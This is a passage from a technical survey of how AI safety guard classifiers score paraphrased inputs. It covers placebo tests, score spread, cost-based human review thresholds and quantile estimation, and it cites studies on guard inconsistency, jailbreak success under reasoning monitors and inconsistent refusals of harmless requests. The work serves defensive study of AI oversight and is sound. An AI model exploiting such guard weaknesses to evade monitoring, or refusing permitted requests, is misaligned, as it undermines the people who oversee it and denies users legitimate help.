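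Precision may be higher in real use. Only a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent, whereas a model told to preserve meaning probably does so most of the time. But its failures are likely to be near misses, which are harder to detect than unrelated sentences. The published counts imply that the filter accepted 57% of the equivalent pairs and 37% of the pairs rated between 3.5 and 4. If 80% of a model's paraphrases were equivalent and the rest were near misses like these, 86% of the accepted paraphrases would be equivalent. A set of nine accepted paraphrases would then contain, on average, slightly more than one that is not equivalent.

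In one of their examples, Llama Guard 8B gave "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" an unsafe score of 0.50 and the paraphrase "They should go back to their own country" a score of 0.98 (both converted from safety scores). The original reads like a legal notice, while the paraphrase is a familiar insult to immigrants, so a guard should score them differently. After skew-aware training the scores were 0.81 and 0.94, which means the guard became more consistent mostly by raising the notice's score toward the insult's.

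In another example, the disagreement looks like the guard's mistake. A sentence calling for people with mental disabilities to be excluded from society scored 0.74, while a paraphrase that recommended the same thing "for their own protection" scored 0.13. The paraphrase adds a kinder motive but still calls for segregation.

Researchers who check generated rewordings by hand find many they can't use. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) rewrote English posts in a mixture of Tamil and English to test a hate-speech detector. They discarded about a quarter of the rewritten posts because the meaning had drifted, the text was garbled or the original label no longer fitted. Mixing languages is harder than paraphrasing within English, so the share of unusable rewordings may be lower for ordinary paraphrases.

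Automatic checks can be much looser. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tests whether language models refuse some versions of a harmless request and accept others. Its dataset, ParaGuard, contains five variants of each of 2,000 prompts. Each variant had to score at least 0.60 for similarity to the original, based on numerical representations of the two sentences, where identical sentences score 1. Two prompts on the same subject can pass that test even if they ask for different things. One of the rewriting methods also softened or hardened keywords, which can change how dangerous a request is.

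ParaGuard also includes only prompts whose risk a group of classifiers scored between 0.30 and 0.70. Inconsistent answers to these borderline prompts are weaker evidence of a fault than inconsistent scores for a polite refusal.

### Rewordings and a placebo

Demirkiran and Ernstberger controlled the meaning much more tightly in their benchmark, LinguaGuardBench. They took 58 requests that users had made to AI agents and reworded each in six ways: one version with typing errors, four in different styles written by a language model, and one paraphrase written by a person. The rewordings had to keep names, dates, amounts and file names, and couldn't add urgency or permission. Two language models checked that the task was the same, and a person read every version. The guards then judged 1,220 agent actions, each with the original request and with its rewordings.

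With gpt-oss-120b, about 13% of verdicts changed after rewording, the highest rate of any guard. But 12.7% changed after the spacing placebo, so the wording itself accounted for almost none of the instability. With ShieldAgent, a guard built for checking agents, only about 5% of verdicts changed after rewording and 1.6% after the placebo. Without the placebo, gpt-oss-120b would have looked far more sensitive to wording than ShieldAgent, when it was actually less sensitive.

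For general-purpose guards, the excess over the placebo was at most 1.4 percentage points on average and at most 2.3 points for any single style. The apparent conflict with the frequent flips that Pinneri and Louizos found arises because the researchers here reworded only the request, not the action under judgment. In 60% of cases, the record of the agent's earlier steps already repeated most of the request's wording. The best guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the original request altogether, so rewording it could not have changed much.

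Most of the guards could also give only three scores (0, 0.5 and 1), so smaller changes would not have shown up. The low rates therefore don't show that guards handle paraphrases of harmful content consistently.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) also found little effect of wording after strict checks on the paraphrases. It asked language models which of two things they would deal with first, such as a watercolor or a dog caught in the rain. Each paraphrase had to preserve the meaning and the task's constraints, sound natural and differ substantially in wording. The researchers inspected 50 of the 262 accepted paraphrases and found no changes in meaning. Across four models, they detected no reliable shift in the overall rate of each choice. But individual answers can change in opposite directions without changing that rate, so this is weaker evidence of consistency than a count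 of changed verdicts.

An operator can also run a placebo test by scoring nine copies of a text that differ only in spacing. If their scores are as spread out as those of nine paraphrases, the spread is no evidence that the wording or meaning matters. The operator could then average the scores of the copies instead, which avoids the risk that a paraphrase changes the meaning.

### Spread as a sign of mistakes

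Instruction paraphrases leave the judged text unchanged, so a change in its meaning can't explain the spread in scores. Charles Weng and colleagues sorted the inputs by the standard deviation of their 15 scores and counted how many wordings led the model to misclassify each one. The most variable tenth of inputs had more mistakes than the least variable tenth on all 14 model-benchmark pairs, with average mistake rates of 49% and 23%. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for Llama to 39 for InternVL, both on HoliSafe-Bench.

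Part of this difference is arithmetic, because when the wordings disagree about an input, some of them must be wrong. In the most variable tenth of inputs, 38% of the wordings were in the minority on average, so the mistake rate would have been 38% even if the majority had always been right. The actual rate of 49% implies that the majority was right on only about 56% of those inputs, assuming the votes were equally close whether it was right or wrong. By the same estimate, it was right on about 80% of the least variable inputs.

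Spread identifies inputs on which the models are unreliable, but not which scores to believe. On the most variable inputs, applying a threshold of 0.5 to the median would have been only slightly better than tossing a coin. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. On HoliSafe-Bench, Llama was wrong 40% of the time even on the tenth of inputs where its scores varied least.

Weng and colleagues note that the association doesn't identify a cause. A difficult image could both make the scores vary and make mistakes more likely. In that case, making the model less sensitive to wording might not make it more accurate.

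### Spread or closeness to the threshold

A natural use for the spread is to decide which texts the system should leave to someone else. Weng and colleagues tested this by setting aside the most uncertain inputs and measuring the error rate on the rest. They always used the mean score for the prediction but tried three measures of uncertainty. One was the standard deviation of the 15 scores. Another was the entropy of the mean score μ,

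−μ log μ − (1 − μ) log(1 − μ),

which is highest when μ is 0.5 and falls to zero as μ approaches 0 or 1. They also tried the closeness of a single prompt's score to 0.5.

Entropy usually worked best. When the researchers averaged the error rate over settings that kept between half and all of the inputs, entropy gave the lowest error on 11 of the 14 pairs and the standard deviation on two. When they set aside only 10% of inputs, entropy was best on eight pairs and the standard deviation on six. The inputs kept using the single prompt had the best-calibrated scores, but not the fewest mistakes.

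A simple identity helps to explain why the spread isn't enough. For paraphrase scores pᵢ with mean μ,

μ(1 − μ) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ.

If μ is the right probability, the left-hand side is the total uncertainty about whether the text is unsafe. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within a wording, and the variance measures the disagreement between wordings. For the nine example scores, this gives 0.209 = 0.124 + 0.085. Nine identical scores of 0.297 would have the same total uncertainty, but none of it would come from disagreement.

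If all 15 wordings give an input a score of 0.5, the spread is zero even though that score favors neither label. Ranking by spread would keep that input, while ranking by entropy would set it aside. When nearly all the scores are close to 0 or 1, almost all the uncertainty comes from disagreement among the wordings, and the two rankings are nearly the same.

### When a review is worth its cost

Weng and colleagues counted all mistakes equally. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, the texts most worth reviewing are no longer the ones with scores near 0.5.

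Suppose a review always gives the right answer and costs c, counted in false alarms. For a text with probability p of being unsafe, passing it costs r × p on average, flagging it costs 1 − p, and reviewing it costs c. Review is cheapest when c is below both of the other costs, which means that

c/r < p < 1 − c.

This range exists only if c is less than r/(1 + r). When r = 1, the rule is to review when p is between c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) attributes this version to Chow (1970).

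| Cost of a review, c | Review range for p when r = 1 | Review range for p when r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.025 to 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.06 to 0.75 |
| 0.50 | Never | 0.125 to 0.50 |
| 0.64 | Never | 0.16 to 0.36 |
| 0.80 | Never | Never |

In the nine-score example at r = 4, flagging is the automatic action with the lower expected cost, 0.70, so a review is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.70.

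A review avoids the most expected cost when p equals the ordinary decision threshold, 1/(1 + r). At r = 4, reviewing a text with p = 0.2 avoids an expected cost of 0.8, while reviewing one with p = 0.5 avoids only 0.5. Ranking by entropy would put the text with p = 0.5 first. An operator with limited reviewing time should instead rank texts by the expected cost of the better automatic action, which is the smaller of r × p and 1 − p.

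Reviewers also make mistakes. If r = 4, c = 0.25, and reviewers miss 10% of unsafe texts and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, the range worth reviewing shrinks from 0.06–0.75 to 0.08–0.52. The upper limit moves more because automatically flagging a text that is probably unsafe is safer than giving it to a reviewer who might pass it.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the costs of reviews and mistakes in a content moderation system. It bases the cost of a review on the reviewer's time and wage, and the cost of a mistake on the business lost when customers leave. A review costs about 64% as much as a mistake, so sending an answer to a reviewer makes sense only if the answer is more than 64% likely to be wrong. The paper's formula lowers this threshold to 32% because it counts the benefit of catching a mistake twice, once as a cost avoided and again as a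 credit.

The cost-based range requires accurate probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that exact probabilities are impossible to obtain in practice. An operator can instead choose the two cut-offs from labelled examples. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues chose theirs to minimize the number of reviews while passing at most 5% of hateful posts and flagging at most 10% of other posts. Their system passed posts that scored below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to review. If the scores had been calibrated, those cut-offs would have implied a review cost of 0.2 and a cost ratio of about 6.5.

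### Sending unstable texts to review

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues also tried a rule that sent a post to review whenever its English and mixed-language versions led to different actions. This reduced automatic errors on the mixed-language posts but required more reviews. The two versions led to different actions for 26.5% of posts, and some other posts went to review in both versions. The published rates imply that the rule sent between 35% and 40% of posts to reviewers, compared with 14% when the system used only the English version.

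Such a rule is easier to justify when there is a third action with milder consequences. *SFCoT* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks a language model's reasoning as the model writes it. The model continues after a clearly safe step and stops at a clearly unsafe one. When a step falls in between, the system paraphrases it several times and calculates the mean and variance of the safety scores. If the variance is above a set limit, the system rewrites the step.

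Adding this check reduced the share of successful jailbreak attempts from 18.5% to 12.3%. These percentages are consistent with the researchers' sample of 195 prompts, which would make the difference 12 prompts. They removed the whole check for this comparison, so the result doesn't show whether using the variance is better than using the mean alone. Rewriting harmed output quality much less than stopping the model at every uncertain step. A language model rated the output 4.6 out of 5 with rewriting and 2.1 with stopping.

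Variance also doesn't show whether the outliers are high or low. Subtracting each of the nine example scores from 1 turns a mostly safe-looking set into a mostly unsafe-looking one but leaves the variance at 0.085. The reversed scores have a mean of 0.703, so at r = 4, passing the text would cost 2.81 on average and flagging it would cost 0.30. A review that costs 0.5 would therefore be worthwhile for the original set but not for the reversed one.

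The best use of the spread is to improve the estimate of p. Suppose labelled examples show that 45% of texts with scores like the nine in the example are unsafe, but only 20% of texts with nine scores near 0.297 are. If r = 4 and a review costs 0.6, the operator should flag the texts whose scores disagree and review those whose scores agree. A rule that sends only unstable texts to review would instead review the first group and not the second.

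*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model can be more confident about the posts that divide human raters, such as satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language. The spread of scores across paraphrases may miss these posts too, since a guard can give every wording the same confident score. An operator who wants people to judge contested texts should therefore check whether the spread predicts human disagreement before relying on it.

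Bachar and colleagues also let the model output a reason when it can't decide a case. If the reason is missing evidence, the case goes to a senior reviewer, and if it is a gap in the policy, moderators can revise the policy.

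## How many paraphrases each statistic needs

The best statistic for the given error costs may be one that a handful of scores can't estimate well. In the nine-score example at r = 4, the statistic that minimizes pinball loss is the 0.8 quantile, which is 0.70. Nine other paraphrases of the same text would give a different 0.8 quantile, perhaps by enough to reverse the verdict. The mean and the median would also change, but much less.

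### Standard errors for the nine scores

A statistic's standard error is how much it typically varies from one set of paraphrases to the next. For the mean of n independent scores with standard deviation s, the standard error is s/√n, or about 0.10 for the nine scores.

For a quantile at level q, Prendergast and Staudte (2015), in *Distribution-free confidence intervals for quantiles and differences of quantiles*, use a large-sample result that amounts to

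√(q(1 − q)/n) / f,

where f is the density of scores at the quantile, meaning the share of scores per unit of distance. Where the density is low, neighboring scores lie far apart, and a slightly different set of paraphrases can move the quantile across a wide gap.

The neighboring scores give a rough estimate of f. The eighth score's neighbors are 0.35 and 0.92, so about two-ninths of the distribution lies in a range of 0.57, and f is about 0.39. The median's neighbors are 0.12 and 0.20, so the same share lies in a range of 0.08, and f is about 2.8.

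| Statistic | Value | Standard error with nine scores | Scores needed for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.15 | 0.06 | 13 |
| Mean | 0.297 | 0.10 | 38 |
| Quantile at level 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 420 |

The 0.8 quantile has a larger standard error than the median entirely because of the low density there, since √(q(1 − q)) is smaller at 0.8 than at 0.5. If the long tail were on the low side instead, as it is when each score is subtracted from 1, the 0.8 quantile would have a standard error of only about 0.03. The maximum isn't in the table because it tends to rise as the operator adds paraphrases.

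These figures are rough. A reply on the R mailing list, *standard error for quantile*, warns that the formula may not help much with small samples. Prendergast and Staudte note that the density is harder to estimate than the quantile itself, so an operator with nine scores can't even measure the uncertainty well.

### Quantiles that nine scores may not reach

Whatever the density of the scores, each independent score has a 90% chance of falling below the true 0.9 quantile, so all nine scores fall below it with probability 0.9⁹, or 39%. When that happens, even the maximum underestimates the quantile. By the same calculation, the operator needs 29 paraphrases for a 95% chance that at least one score reaches the quantile.

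| Cost ratio r | Quantile level | Chance that all nine scores fall below it | Scores needed for a 95% chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2% | 5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 13% | 14 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 39% | 29 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 63% | 59 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 91% | 299 |

Estimating the quantile accurately takes more scores than reaching it. If the scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution, the eighth-lowest of nine is on average at the population's 0.8 level. But in 90% of sets it falls between levels 0.57 and 0.96, which correspond to cost ratios of 1.3 and 23. An operator who intends r = 4 could therefore be applying a very different ratio to any particular text.

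Nine scores are also too few to distinguish most cost ratios, since every r between 3.5 and 8 selects the same score. With n scores, the quantile rule selects the maximum when r exceeds n − 1. With three paraphrases and r = 4, the operator therefore acts on the worst one. At r = 99, the rule needs at least 100 paraphrases to select a score other than the maximum.

If the operator only needs a verdict, the number of alarms matters more than the exact value of the quantile. At r = 4, two alarms out of nine wordings are enough to flag a text. If 10% of a text's possible wordings score above the policy line, the text should pass, but nine random wordings produce two or more alarms 23% of the time. If 30% score above the line, the text should be flagged, but nine random wordings produce fewer than two alarms 20% of the time. With 30 wordings, where the rule requires seven alarms, these error rates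 fall to 3% and 16%.

### One list, several 0.8 quantiles

Software can give several values for the example's 0.8 quantile, including the interpolated 0.49 mentioned earlier. NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing, offers nine standard definitions of a quantile and some variants. Most of them calculate a position in the sorted list and interpolate if it falls between two scores. The default places the 0.8 quantile of nine scores at position 0.8 × (9 − 1) + 1 = 7.4, two-fifths of the way from the seventh score to the eighth. The "inverted_cdf" method instead multiplies 0.8 by 9 and rounds the result, 7.2, up to 8, so it returns the eighth score.

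| NumPy method | Quantile at level 0.8 | Quantile at level 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| linear (default) | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| median_unbiased | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| inverted_cdf | 0.70 | 0.92 |

At a policy line of 0.5, the text passes only under the default method. According to NumPy's documentation, the median-unbiased method is probably the best when the distribution is unknown. An operator who wants the vote-counting rule needs "inverted_cdf", which always returns one of the scores.

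Python's statistics module has a different default quantile method from NumPy's. *bpo-36546*, a change to Python's documentation, describes that default as suitable for samples from a population that can contain more extreme values. Paraphrases fit that description because another rewording could always score higher. For the example, Python's default gives 0.70 and 0.92, the same as "inverted_cdf". Moving code from one library to the other could therefore change verdicts even if the guard, the paraphrases and r stay the same.

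The definitions converge as the number of scores grows. With 90 scores, the NumPy default uses position 72.2 and "inverted_cdf" uses position 72. Scores that close in rank usually differ little.

### Similar paraphrases carry less information

The calculations so far assume independent scores, but paraphrases from one generator tend to resemble each other. A language model may keep the same sentence structure and change only a few words, so a feature the paraphrases share can raise or lower all their scores together.

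If any two scores have a correlation of ρ, the mean of n scores is as precise as the mean of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, nine scores carry as much information about the mean as 1.8 independent scores. A hundred would be worth 1.98, and no number of them would be worth more than 2.

The operator can't see this problem in the scores, because a shift that affects all nine paraphrases doesn't increase the spread among them, so the usual formula leaves it out. At ρ = 0.5, the standard error of 0.10 for the mean would be too small by a factor of about three. The same correlation also makes high quantiles harder to estimate. If the log-odds are normally distributed, it raises the chance that all nine scores fall below the true 0.9 quantile from 39% to about 61%.

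Using several generators would reduce the correlation, but it would also change which wordings the statistic describes. Pinneri and Louizos told their paraphrasing model to keep the original tone, which excludes most of the ways people might express the same thing. When paraphrases used unusual styles such as pirate talk, the untrained guards' flip rate for clearly safe originals rose from 0.25% to 6.47% for Llama Guard 8B and from 0.77% to 49.44% for Granite Guardian 2B.

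More paraphrases in the original tone would have made the estimate for that tone more precise, but they would not have revealed this. The operator first has to decide which wordings matter, such as those of ordinary users or those an attacker might try, and then sample from them. For a high quantile, this choice may matter more than the number of paraphrases, because a style that makes up a tenth of the sample can account for most of the highest scores.

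### Skewness from three scores

The skew-aware training rule uses the scores twice, first to measure the skew and then to calculate the chosen percentile. Bowley's skewness resists outliers, but it is very sensitive to scores near the middle.

Suppose the operator has only every other score from the example: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.92. The quartiles are the second and fourth scores, so the skewness depends only on the middle three scores. On the log-odds scale it is 0.41, a clear right skew in the unsafe scores. If the middle score were 0.25 instead of 0.15, the skewness would be −0.39. The rule would switch from its most lenient percentile to its strictest, raising the training target from 0.10 to 0.35.

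With all nine scores, the same change to the 0.15 lowers the skewness from 0.41 to −0.03. The set then counts as symmetric, and the target rises from 0.10 to roughly 0.25.

Such values can easily arise by chance. Suppose a text's log-odds are spread evenly over some range, so they have no skew. With five scores, the middle one is equally likely to be anywhere between its two neighbors, which makes every skewness from −1 to 1 equally likely. The skewness is therefore above 0.4 or below −0.4 in 60% of sets. With nine scores this still happens in 43% of sets, so the example's skewness is weak evidence that the text's scores are skewed.

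The skewness also depends on how quartiles are defined. The earlier set with seven scores from 0.10 to 0.18 and two of 0.90 and 0.95 has a skewness close to zero with NumPy's default. With Python's default, the upper quartile falls halfway between 0.18 and 0.90 on the log-odds scale, and the skewness is 0.74. To reproduce a skew-aware target, a developer therefore needs to know the percentiles, the number of paraphrases and the quartile definition.

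### Three to seven prompts for the mean

The mean needs far fewer queries. Charles Weng and colleagues tested this by averaging every possible subset of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 of their 15 instruction paraphrases. These are the NLLs, averaged over the 14 model-benchmark pairs:

| Prompts averaged | NLL of the median subset | Range of the middle 80% of subsets | Share of the 15-prompt gain |
|---|---|---|---|
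| 1 | 1.536 | 1.169 to 2.070 | – |
| 3 | 1.024 | 0.661 to 1.283 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.890 | 0.641 to 1.110 | 76% |
| 7 | 0.831 | 0.641 to 1.015 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.684 | 0.653 to 0.908 | 100% |
| 15 | 0.684 | – | 100% |

Three prompts give most of the benefit of all 15. One likely reason is that a single prompt with a different result is enough to pull the mean away from 0 or 1. But the choice of prompts still matters, since some sets of three did better than all 15 and others did almost twice as badly.

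Averaging helped even when the prompts were very similar. Five of the 15 prompts allowed only a one-letter answer. On all 14 pairs, averaging those five gave a lower NLL than using the one of them that had done best on the training data. The median improvement was 0.170, compared with 0.449 for the same comparison with all 15 prompts.

This budget applies only to the mean and only to instruction paraphrases. With three scores, the 0.8 quantile is the same as the maximum, so an operator using an upper quantile can't rely on the 60% figure.

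### Getting more from the same scores

A smoothed estimator makes a quantile depend less on one or two scores. The best-known one, by Harrell and Davis, is a weighted average of all the sorted scores. *Global comparisons of medians and other quantiles in a one-way design* (2015) explains that the weights come from a beta distribution with parameters (n + 1)q and (n + 1)(1 − q). For the 0.8 quantile of nine scores, the eighth score gets 36% of the weight, the ninth 26%, the seventh 23% and the other six the rest. The estimate for the example is 0.60.

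If the eighth score were 0.40 instead of 0.70, the ordinary quantile would fall by 0.30 but the smoothed one by only 0.11. However, the smoothed estimate depends on the top score. It also depends on the scale used for averaging, and averaging the log-odds with the same weights gives 0.64.

Harrell (2011), in *the standard error of the quantile*, says the method is more accurate than the ordinary sample quantile in small to moderate samples. A simulation in *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods* (2020) supports this for the 95th percentile of normally distributed data, where the method had less bias in samples below 100. But the 2015 paper on medians and quantiles notes that no estimator is always the most precise, and that the ordinary sample median is more precise when the tails are heavy enough. *A Quantile Shift Approach To Main Effects And Interactions*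 (2023) suggests a trimmed version when outliers are a concern. In a guard, trimming could remove the scores the operator wanted a high quantile to capture. Smoothing can't produce an estimate above the highest score, so it doesn't help when none of the nine paraphrases scores in the tail.

Pooling across texts provides more data for estimating a quantile. *Comparisons of two quantile regression smoothers* (2015) estimates a quantile for one case from the outcomes of similar cases. An operator could group texts with similar mean scores and measure how far their 0.8 quantiles usually lie above their means. If the usual distance were 1.0 on the log-odds scale, the estimated 0.8 quantile for the example would be 0.47. This replaces a noisy quantile with a more stable mean plus a shared adjustment, but it underestimates the quantile for texts with unusually long upper tails.

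A learned conditional quantile also pools across texts, and it is usually better to train it on many texts with one paraphrase each than on a few texts with many. If scores for the same text have a correlation of 0.5, 9,000 scores from 1,000 texts carry as much information about an overall average as 1,800 independent scores. One score from each of 9,000 unrelated texts would give 9,000 independent scores.

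The operator can check the model by scoring one new paraphrase of each of 1,000 new texts. About 80% of the scores should fall below the predictions, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Repeating the check for each type of text would show whether predictions that are too high for one type are offsetting predictions that are too low for another.
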